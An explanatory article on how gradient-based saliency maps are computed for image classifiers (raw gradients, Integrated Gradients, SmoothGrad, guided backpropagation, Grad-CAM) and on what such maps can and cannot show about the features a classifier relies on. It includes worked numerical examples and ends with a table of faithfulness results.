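# What gradient-based saliency maps reveal about the features image classifiers use

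## What is a saliency map supposed to tell us about a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes down the rules they use to separate zebras from horses. A saliency map gives each pixel of a photograph a number for its importance to the classifier's output. It usually appears as a heat map, brighter where the numbers are larger. Gradient-based saliency maps use calculus to find the pixels where a very small change would alter the classifier's score the most.

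*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought the technique to deep image classifiers with the modest aim of ranking the pixels of one image by their influence on the score for one class. People who look at such a map usually want to know more than this, such as whether the classifier answered "zebra" because of the stripes, the horse-like body or the dry grass in the background.

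### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the format that Farhadi and Pratt (2026) describe in a University of Washington lecture, each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels therefore contains 1,440,000 numbers.

A convolutional network, the type of classifier that Simonyan and colleagues studied, processes this grid in layers. Its basic part is the filter, a small block of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats the process. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large sum where a bright area lies to the left of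 a dark one, so it detects vertical edges. In a Stanford course, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) apply six filters of 5 by 5 to an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each filter fits into 28 by 28 positions, so the filters produce six new grids of that size, which they call activation maps.

Two simpler operations usually follow. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes 6. Later layers apply their own filters to the activation maps of earlier ones, so a filter deep in the network can respond to a combination of edges, such as an eye.

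The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With logits of 4 for "zebra", 2 for "horse" and 1 for "tiger", the probability of "zebra" is about 84%. If the horse logit drops to 0, the probability of "zebra" rises to about 94%, although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues used the logits because a class's probability can rise merely when the other classes' logits fall.

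Before training, the weights are random and the scores are meaningless. A number called the seed determines these starting weights and other random choices, such as the order of the training images. Training goes through a large collection of labelled photographs (1.2 million in 1,000 classes for Simonyan and colleagues' network) in batches, and after each batch it adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

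That direction comes from derivatives. A derivative measures how much a function's output changes when one input changes slightly. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, writes it as (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h for a small step h. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. For a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and took derivatives with respect to the pixels. If changing one pixel's green value from 120 to 121 raises the zebra logit from 4.000 to 4.003, the derivative for that value is about 0.003. The input gradient lists the derivatives for every channel of every pixel, and it can be turned into a picture in several ways.

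### Maps of human gaze and maps of classifiers

The term "saliency map" is older than its use for classifiers, and its original meaning is still current. Itti and Koch (2001) trace the term to a 1985 proposal by Koch and Ullman about visual attention in people and other primates. In this older sense, a saliency map marks the places in a scene that draw the eye. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, built one from 42 intermediate maps, 6 for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for edge orientation. In a photograph containing an orange telephone box, their model selected the box first because of its colour contrast, although it had no class labels and could not recognise telephone boxes.

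Researchers can check maps that predict human gaze against recordings of where people look. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) report in *Raising the Ceiling* that the best gaze-prediction models now match or exceed the traditional estimates of how well one group of viewers predicts another, and conclude that those estimates were too low. No comparable recording exists for a classifier. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls the lack of any ground truth the big issue with all such methods, and illustrates it with an image of a bowl of ramen that a network correctly labelled "soup bowl". One kind of map highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and either could be right.

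*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) cautions that a heat map represents what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition. A map therefore shouldn't be trusted just because it highlights the object, and one that highlights the background may be an accurate account of a bad classifier.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Much of the confusion about these maps comes from the word "feature", which researchers use for three things. Sometimes it means a region of the photograph, such as the zebra's head or a patch of grass. Sometimes it means a visual property, such as colour or texture, which can extend over the whole animal. It can also mean a filter or group of filters inside the network that responds to a particular kind of input.

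Everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish the visual properties, so they need definitions. The definitions below largely follow *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a study of convolutional networks (CNNs) and other classifiers.

| Property | Meaning | In a photograph of a zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Hue, regardless of where it lies or what pattern it forms | Black and white against yellow grass |
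| Outline | The edges that bound an object | The line where the animal meets the grass |
| Global shape | The arrangement of the whole object | A long head and neck, a barrel-shaped body, four legs |
| Local shape | The contours of small parts | The curve of an ear or a hoof |
| Texture | Fine, repeating surface detail | The stripes |

Burgert and colleagues separate global from local shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall arrangement but leaves many parts recognisable. Using a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts as well.

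A heat map holds one number per location, so the only features it shows directly are regions, but it can be informative about those. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and reached an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That was a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, without object positions.

Knowing which region a saliency map highlights is sometimes enough to guess which feature the classifier uses. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, presents a cat-and-dog classifier whose training photographs of cats all carried a watermark in the corner. Its saliency maps are mostly strongest on the watermark, and since there is little else in that corner, the reader can guess what the classifier learned. The article also presents a second classifier,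 which relies on the colour of the animal. Its maps correctly highlight the face and body, but the reader would naturally and wrongly conclude that it recognises cats by their anatomy.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe the same difficulty with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. Their heat map, made with a related method that passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, was brightest on the bird's head, at the black eye and a red stripe, but it did not show whether colour or shape had mattered there. They then calculated the contribution of individual filters inside the network and looked up the images to which each filter contributed most. By this measure, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage, which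 is on the torso, not the head. The filter labels, such as "dots" and "red spot", are the researchers' own interpretations of the example images, so this method of identifying the visual property also involves some guesswork, though it provides more evidence than a bright patch does.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the general complaint that saliency maps show which parts of an image influence a model but leave people to guess what type of feature it found there. The maps also influence those guesses. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 participants examples of a network's successes and failures, then asked them to predict whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs. The half who also saw heat maps for the examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with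 55.1% for the rest and 50% expected by chance.

The participants' explanations differed more than their scores did. Of the features named by those who saw maps, 83.9% could be pointed to on or near the animal, such as legs, fur or outline, against 54.6% for those who did not. The group with maps also mentioned colour and background less often. The study covered one network, two classes and the same layer-by-layer kind of map, so the exact figures may not carry over to gradients. Gradient maps probably share the underlying limitation, though, because overall colour, contrast and lighting are properties of the whole image and cannot be marked at any single pixel.

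### Sensitivity and reliance

Even for a region, "important" can refer to either sensitivity or reliance. Sensitivity is how much the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Reliance is how much accuracy falls when a visual property is completely removed from the images.

A car's speed on a motorway relies completely on fuel but has almost no sensitivity to the amount. Removing a spoonful of petrol from a full tank doesn't change the speed, but the car stops if the tank is empty. The opposite is true of the brakes. A light touch on the pedal changes the speed at once, but a car with no brakes would cruise just as fast on a straight road.

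An input gradient measures how sensitive a classifier's score is to small changes in each pixel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, for a classifier of cars, the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car in the first place. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine the map for a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would reveal the missing parts of the bird and raise the score for "rooster", so a sensitivity map may mark the flowers even though they are not evidence of a rooster. They offer this as an illustration, not a measurement, and the changes that a gradient describes are far too small to uncover a bird. But the example shows that high values can mark pixels where a change would raise the score,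 as well as pixels that are evidence for the class.

The two quantities also differ in scope, since sensitivity describes a classifier's response to a single image and reliance describes its performance over many. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that changing even one pixel of an image may produce a very different saliency map. Burgert and colleagues measure reliance by suppressing one property at a time, such as colour, and comparing accuracy on the altered images with accuracy on the originals. Whatever its saliency maps look like, a classifier that recognises 90 of 100 photographs in colour and 45 in grey has lost half its accuracy.

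### Stripes or silhouette

A saliency map that highlights a whole zebra does not show that the classifier recognises zebras by their stripes rather than their silhouette. The silhouette encloses the same pixels as the stripes, so a classifier that had learned only the general build of a horse could produce the same map.

The map would need finer detail, with large values along the borders between black and white across the flank, and small values where the zebra meets the grass. This would be better evidence, but stripes are among the sharpest edges in any photograph of a zebra, so a procedure that merely traced edges would draw them without using a classifier. The stripes in the map should therefore fade or change when someone replaces the trained weights with random ones. They should also return when someone retrains the network from a different seed, since otherwise they may be an accident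 of one training run.

The map must also agree with how the classifier responds to larger changes in the photograph. If an experimenter paints the zebra an even grey without changing its outline, the score for "zebra" should fall sharply. If the experimenter cuts the picture into squares and shuffles them, so that the stripes survive inside each square but the silhouette does not, most of the score should remain. Some of the drop for the grey zebra may occur because the image is unusual, rather than because the stripes are gone. Repeating the tests over many images, and with more than one way of removing the stripes, reduces that worry. Alqaraawi and colleagues also mention a method by Kim and co-workers that directly measures how sensitive the class "zebra" is to a user-defined concept of stripes. This method requires somebody to think of stripes first, whereas saliency maps were appealing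 because they might reveal a cue nobody had thought of.

What a saliency map can reveal about a classifier's use of colour, outline, shape and texture therefore depends on whether the structure visible in the map comes from the network or from the photograph. It also depends on whether that structure persists when the network is retrained from another random initialisation, and whether it includes the fine detail that recognition needs.

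## How is a saliency map computed from input gradients?

Simonyan and colleagues' method computes a saliency map from a trained classifier, a photograph and a chosen class. A forward pass through the network gives the class scores, and a backward pass gives the derivatives of the chosen class's score with respect to the photograph's pixels. A few simple operations then turn these derivatives into a picture.

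In the forward pass, the network computes its logits and the software stores the intermediate values. The user then chooses one class's logit. Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for the highest-scoring class, but a map can be computed for any class, so a photograph of a zebra also has a map for "horse".

The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 for the chosen logit and 0 for all the others, and works back towards the pixels one layer at a time. At a filter, it multiplies the incoming derivative by the filter's weights, and adds up the products wherever one value contributed to several sums. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise. At a max pooling block, the derivative goes to the largest value, so in a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6, only the 6 receives it. This procedure is called backpropagation, and it is also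 used in training. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the pixel values. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take 150,528 extra forward passes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Each pixel now has three derivatives, one per color channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Derivatives of 0.003 for red, −0.008 for green and 0.001 for blue become 0.008, so the map doesn't show the derivative's sign or which channel it came from. They repeated the procedure on ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged the results, so their published maps are probably smoother than maps made from a single gradient.

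The last step converts the numbers to brightness. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so dividing everything by the maximum can leave the picture almost entirely black. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, recommend first capping the values at the 99th percentile. They also found that absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This may be because a ball produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. Because of the rescaling, two equally bright maps can come from gradients of very different sizes.

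### The straight-line approximation

Simonyan and colleagues justified the method by starting with a much simpler classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of each weight is then a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image x₀ it behaves approximately like one:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w is the gradient of S at x₀.

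This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved surface with the flat one tangent to it at x₀. The larger a pixel's derivative, the smaller the change needed to move the score by a given amount. Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the formula.

A network with two grey pixels, a and b, is small enough to check by hand:

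h1 = ReLU(2a − b)

h2 = ReLU(b − a)

S = 3·h1 − 4·h2

| | a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | a = 0.8, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Score S | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Gradient for (a, b) | (6, −3) | (10, −7) |
| Gradient times input | 4.8 − 0.9 = 3.9 | 8.0 − 6.3 = 1.7 |

When b is 0.3, the second ReLU receives −0.5 and is off. Only h1 contributes, so the derivative is 3 × 2 = 6 for a and 3 × (−1) = −3 for b. When b is 0.9, the second ReLU is also on. It adds (−4) × (−1) = 4 to the derivative for a and (−4) × 1 = −4 to the derivative for b, so the derivatives become 10 and −7.

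The score changes continuously as b increases, but the gradient jumps at b = 0.8, where the score is 2.4 and the second ReLU switches on. Pixel a's saliency rises from 6 to 10 because its neighbour became brighter, even though the value of a has not changed. The Taylor formula for the first image is exact until the ReLU switches on and wrong after that. At b = 0.9 it predicts a score of 3.9 − 3 × 0.6 = 2.1, while the true score is 1.7.

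The last row of the table multiplies each pixel value by its derivative. The products sum to S for both images because the network computes a plain weighted sum of the pixel values as long as no ReLU switches on or off. That sum is 6a − 3b for the first image and 10a − 7b for the second.

### From a map to a box around the object

To draw boxes around objects for the 2013 competition, Simonyan and colleagues combined saliency maps with colour segmentation, because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. They sampled the object's colours from pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency and the background's colours from pixels below the 30th. GraphCut, a program that segments images by colour, then assigned every pixel to the object or the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected group of object pixels.

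Their error rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than that of their previous year's entry, which used a fully supervised method. This is reasonable evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but weak evidence about finer detail, because the colour segmentation partly determined the extent of each object.

### Logits or probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues also used gradients to generate images that score highly for a class. When they maximised the class's probability instead of its logit, the results were "not visually prominent". For saliency maps, the main problem with probabilities is that their gradients are close to zero when the classifier is confident.

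With two classes, softmax reduces to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = z₁ − z₂ is the difference between the logits. The derivative of p with respect to d is e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))², which equals p(1 − p). Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives

∇p = p(1 − p) · (∇z₁ − ∇z₂).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. The gradient of the probability therefore vanishes as p approaches 1, even if the logits are still highly sensitive to the pixels. Using the logarithm of p removes p from the factor but leaves 1 − p, so the gradient still vanishes.

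The factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling a single map for display cancels it. It matters when researchers compare gradient sizes between images. It also matters when they average gradients over altered copies of one image, because copies with intermediate probabilities dominate the average.

Logits also have a weakness, which Lerma and Lucas (2023) describe in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If brightening a patch of sky raises the logits for every class equally, it has no effect on the probabilities, but the sky is still bright in the logit map for "zebra". Two networks with identical probabilities can therefore have very different logit maps. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients are prone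 to vanishing.

For many classes, the gradient of the probability compares the chosen class with every other:

∇p_c = p_c · Σₖ pₖ (∇z_c − ∇zₖ).

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same form for Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of map, and notes that the subtraction can remove regions that belong to a competing class. When there are two leading classes, taking the gradient of the difference between their logits can also remove these regions, without the shrinking factor. The resulting map is about why the classifier scores "zebra" above "horse", a narrower question than why it gives "zebra" a high score.

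Experiments don't settle whether to use the gradients of logits or probabilities. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based maps located the relevant region better with logits, while Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities, although Lerma and Lucas had recommended logits for Grad-CAM. The paper also criticises existing methods for often leaving the choice unclear, which makes published maps harder to compare.

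### Saturation

Using the logit avoids the vanishing factor from softmax, but the logit can also saturate. Once a feature has raised the logit as far as it can, a small change to that feature no longer affects the logit, so the gradient with respect to it is zero.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then saturates, staying at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire output. Saturation can also be partial. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that classifies such methods by their mathematical properties, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034.

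The factor p(1 − p) dims the whole map equally, whereas saturation can dim only some pixels. If a zebra's flank has enough contrast to saturate the filters that detect stripes, the flank may be dark in the map while a less important patch of grass is bright, and rescaling the map won't correct this.

### Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel value by its derivative:

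value for pixel i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives one value per channel at each pixel, and estimates how much each pixel contributes to the score instead of how sensitive the score is to it. Pixels with a value of zero always get zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is stored as 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Many networks subtract the average colour from the image first, so average-coloured pixels get zero instead. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map.

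Most networks add constants, called biases, before each ReLU, so the products may not sum to the score. If the first ReLU in the worked example becomes ReLU(2a − b − 0.5), the score at a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 falls from 3.9 to 2.4. The gradient is still (6, −3), so the products still sum to 3.9. The difference of −1.5 is the bias, −0.5, times the derivative of the score with respect to that ReLU's input, 3. Sarpong and Commey describe a method called FullGrad, which adds these bias terms so that the total equals the score.

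Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with both biases and saturation. It starts from a baseline image x′, often entirely black, and fades in the photograph along a straight line. It averages the gradient over all the images on the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

value for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

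α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral, and the map has the same resolution as the image. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, the full output.

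When the worked network includes its bias, the first ReLU stays off for the first 38% of the path from black. The average gradient is therefore about 62% of (6, −3), and Integrated Gradients assigns the pixels 2.95 and −0.55, which sum to the correct score of 2.4. Without the bias, the gradient is constant along the path, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same values as gradient × input.

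The choice of baseline changes the map. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁ · x₂ and both inputs equal to 1. A baseline of (0, 0) assigns 0.5 to each input, but a baseline of (1, 0) assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. For photographs, they report that switching from a black baseline to an average-image baseline can flip the sign of most pixels' attributions.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad leaves the derivatives alone but averages them over noisy copies of the photograph:

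map = (1/n) · Σ ∇S(x + εⱼ), for j from 1 to n.

Each εⱼ is a new set of random numbers from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues suggest about 50 copies, and noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel value range. The map has the same resolution as the photograph. Any effect on its stability between training runs needs separate testing. In the example network, if both pixels are 0.8, the second ReLU is on in about half of the noisy copies. If the noise is too weak to switch off the first ReLU, the average gradient is close to (8, −5), halfway between (6, −3) and (10, −7).

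Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average of the network's scores over the same noise, because the derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives. The identity fails if one takes absolute values before averaging, as their written version of the formula does.

For example, a score with one input might climb with a slope of 2 to a peak and then fall with a slope of −2. Its average absolute slope is 2 everywhere. Smoothing rounds off the peak, but the smoothed score still rises on one side and falls on the other, so its slope can't be 2 everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed derivatives, which gives zero at the peak. Averaging the absolute values instead measures how steep the score is near the image, regardless of whether the positive and negative slopes cancel out.

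### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted clearer pictures of the image regions that activate a particular unit in a network. They changed the backward pass at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation sets the derivative to zero where the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also sets it to zero where the derivative arriving from above is negative:

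value passed down = R if h > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0,

where h is the ReLU's output in the forward pass and R is the value arriving from the layer above. This blocks the paths through units that reduce the score.

In the worked network, the value arriving at h2 is negative (−4), so guided backpropagation blocks it. The result is (6, −3) for both images, although the true gradient for the second is (10, −7). Raising b by 0.01 in the second image lowers the score by 0.07, but the guided values give a drop of 0.03. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method computes an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true one. Its pictures have the photograph's full resolution and sharp outlines, which may come more from the photograph than from the trained network.

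### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, where filters may respond to whole object parts. If Aₖ is the activation map of filter k, with Z positions, the calculation is

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ, summed over all positions in Aₖ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The first line gives each filter a single weight, the average derivative of the logit with respect to the values in its activation map. The second line multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to 0. Suppose two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their activations are 4 and 1, the saliency map's value is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where they are 1 and 5, the total is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the value is 0.

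For VGG and AlexNet, two convolutional networks that were standard at the time, the Grad-CAM map has only 14 by 14 values. When the map is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, each value covers a square 16 pixels wide, which is too coarse to separate narrow stripes. But the maps differ clearly between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog in one photograph, while Grad-CAM highlighted each animal separately. Grad-CAM also located objects better on VGG-16. Its error rate for the top prediction was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the method of Simonyan and colleagues.

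Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation picture to recover the detail. The combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, showed the stripes of a tiger cat. Those stripes came from guided backpropagation, so they are no better evidence about the classifier than the guided backpropagation picture alone.

### Formal properties of the maps

Sarpong and Commey compare these methods by properties that can be proved from their formulas. One, completeness, requires the values in the map to sum to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Another, which Sundararajan and colleagues call "Sensitivity(a)", applies when the photograph and the baseline differ in only one value, by any amount, and have different scores. The map must then give that value a nonzero number. A third, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same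 function to have the same maps.

| Map | Resolution | Completeness | Sensitivity(a) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Pixel | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Pixel | Conditional | Conditional | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | No | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Pixel | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | No | Conditional | Conditional |

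Gradient × input can be complete for a nonlinear function, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they say it is complete only for linear ones. The worked network without biases is nonlinear, yet its products still sum to the score. Scaling both of its pixels by the same positive factor never turns a ReLU on or off, which is enough for completeness with a black baseline.

Implementation invariance also depends on what counts as the output. Two networks with the same probabilities but different logits compute the same function only if the output is the probabilities, and their raw logit gradients can differ. Grad-CAM complicates this further because it uses activation maps from an internal layer, which can differ between networks that produce the same logits.

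Integrated Gradients is the only method in the table with all three properties, but those properties don't determine one correct map. For f = x₁ · x₂, the maps (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) are both complete and differ only because they use different baselines.

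## Why do raw gradient maps look grainy?

A raw gradient map of a zebra is usually a scatter of bright dots, with large differences between neighbouring pixels. Much of the finest grain comes from the operations that shrink the image inside the network, and some of it appears before any training. Readers may mistake the grain for texture that the network has found, because texture is also fine detail.

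### Four explanations

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) reviews three explanations proposed by earlier researchers. One is that the grain is accurate because the scattered pixels really are crucial to the network's decision.

Another reason is that the gradient is discontinuous. In the two-pixel network above, it jumped when one ReLU switched on. A deep network has many ReLUs, so the gradient at one image may differ sharply from the gradient at an almost identical one.

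Saturation, the remaining explanation, leaves informative pixels dark. It doesn't explain why uninformative pixels have a gradient at all, but when the informative pixels are dark, rescaling the map makes the uninformative ones more visible.

Kim and colleagues found no rigorous tests of these explanations and proposed another, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. For example, if a filter's output for a patch of grass is positive, the ReLU passes it on, and the gradient can later flow back to the grass.

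To test whether saliency maps can highlight useless pixels, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They covered the top left corner of every training image with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values, then trained a network on the altered images. A patch that is identical in every image can't help the network tell the classes apart, and accuracy barely changed. The saliency maps still had nonzero values on the patch.

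This is good evidence that a pixel can have a nonzero gradient without carrying useful information, but it doesn't show that the gradient was wrong. The patch never varied during training, so the network was never trained to ignore changes in it. Changing a patch pixel may really have changed the score, which would mean the network was sensitive to the patch without relying on it.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues blocked parts of the activation maps for 100 correctly classified images. Blocking the object reduced the correct class's lead over the next class more than blocking the background did. Yet, judging by eye, they found that the filters seemed to retain background and object about equally often. They also traced the gradient backwards through Inception V4, a large convolutional network, and found that gradient values in the background were small near the output but grew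 as they approached the pixels.

### A checkerboard that ignores the photograph

A filter's stride is the number of positions it moves at each step. With a stride of 2 it skips every other position, which halves the width and height of the grid. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show the effect on the gradient with a 16 by 16 image and a filter with the weights (1, 1; 1, −1). If a 2 by 2 block contains the pixels a and b above c and d, the filter's output is

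y = a + b + c − d.

The blocks don't overlap, so each pixel meets only one weight. The derivative of the sum of all the outputs is therefore 1 for a, b and c, and −1 for d. Across the image, the gradient repeats this pattern:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Herdt and colleagues used an image of all ones, but any other image would give the same result, because the pixel values don't appear in the derivatives. With a stride of 1, the filter would apply all four weights to every pixel away from the border, giving each a derivative of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and leaving no pattern. Taking absolute values would hide this checkerboard, because every derivative is 1 or −1, but it wouldn't hide one from weights of unequal size, such as (3, 1; 1, 1).

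In a deep network, the derivatives arriving from later layers vary from block to block, so the photograph does affect the map. The checkerboard appears on top of that variation. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) points out that the backward pass of a convolution is the same operation that produces checkerboards in computer-generated images. Uneven overlap between filter positions makes the checkerboards worse. When a 3 by 3 filter moves with a stride of 2, some pixels fall under four filter positions and others under only one.

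An extreme case is a 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 2, which *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) identifies in the widely used ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Such a layer passes gradient to only a quarter of its input positions, always on the same grid, though the others may receive some by other paths.

Max pooling produces a less regular pattern, because the position that receives the derivative depends on the values in the block. In a block of 1, 1, 5 and 6, the 6 receives the whole derivative, but if the 5 rises to 7, that position receives it instead. Average pooling replaces the block with its mean, so each value receives a quarter of the derivative. After two rounds of 2 by 2 pooling, max pooling has sent the whole derivative to one of 16 positions, while average pooling has given each a sixteenth. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer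 for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) notes that average pooling is a kind of strided convolution. Its equal weights spread the derivative evenly, so shrinking the grid doesn't have to create a checkerboard.

### Following the grain through a network

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured the grain with Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies make up broad patches, and high frequencies make up changes from one pixel to the next. They computed the strength of each frequency in the maps of 1,000 images, averaged the results, and fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. A steeply falling line indicates smooth maps, and a nearly flat one indicates grain.

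Maps computed from input gradients had more high-frequency content than maps from black-box methods, which alter parts of the image and record how the classifier's score changes. Grad-CAM maps fell in between.

Muzellec and colleagues then measured the gradient at every layer of a trained ResNet-50. Working back from the output, they found that high frequencies jumped at each step where the network had shrunk its grid and changed little between those steps. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so training isn't necessary to produce it. Switching to average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies.

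The jumps alone are weak evidence because the fitted slope also depends on the grid size, which changes at the same steps. Comparing the two kinds of pooling at the same layer avoids that problem. In the ResNet, however, the substitution replaced strided convolutions as well as max pooling, so it can't separate their effects.

VGG16 allows a cleaner comparison because only max pooling shrinks its grids. Max pooling added high frequencies to its gradient and average pooling removed them, while the trained network's convolutions smoothed the gradient between pooling steps. Moving the max-pooling window one position at a time (a stride of 1), so that the grid no longer shrank, also reduced the grain, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

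### FORGrad and the measurement of faithfulness

If the finest grain is mostly a by-product of pooling and striding, removing it should improve the maps. FORGrad, a method from Muzellec and colleagues, converts the gradient into frequencies, deletes those above a cutoff and converts the rest back into a picture. Methods such as SmoothGrad can then use the filtered gradient in place of the original.

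The two main measures of map quality were the deletion score and the insertion score. For the deletion score, a program replaces pixels with a fixed value, starting with the most important. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the class probability should fall quickly, so a low score is good. For the insertion score, the program starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. The class probability should then rise quickly, so a high score is good. Faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

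For each combination of network and method, Muzellec and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest faithfulness on 1,280 ImageNet images, then tested it on 1,280 others. The table shows faithfulness before and after filtering on three networks: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), and a vision transformer (which has no max pooling).

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
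|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
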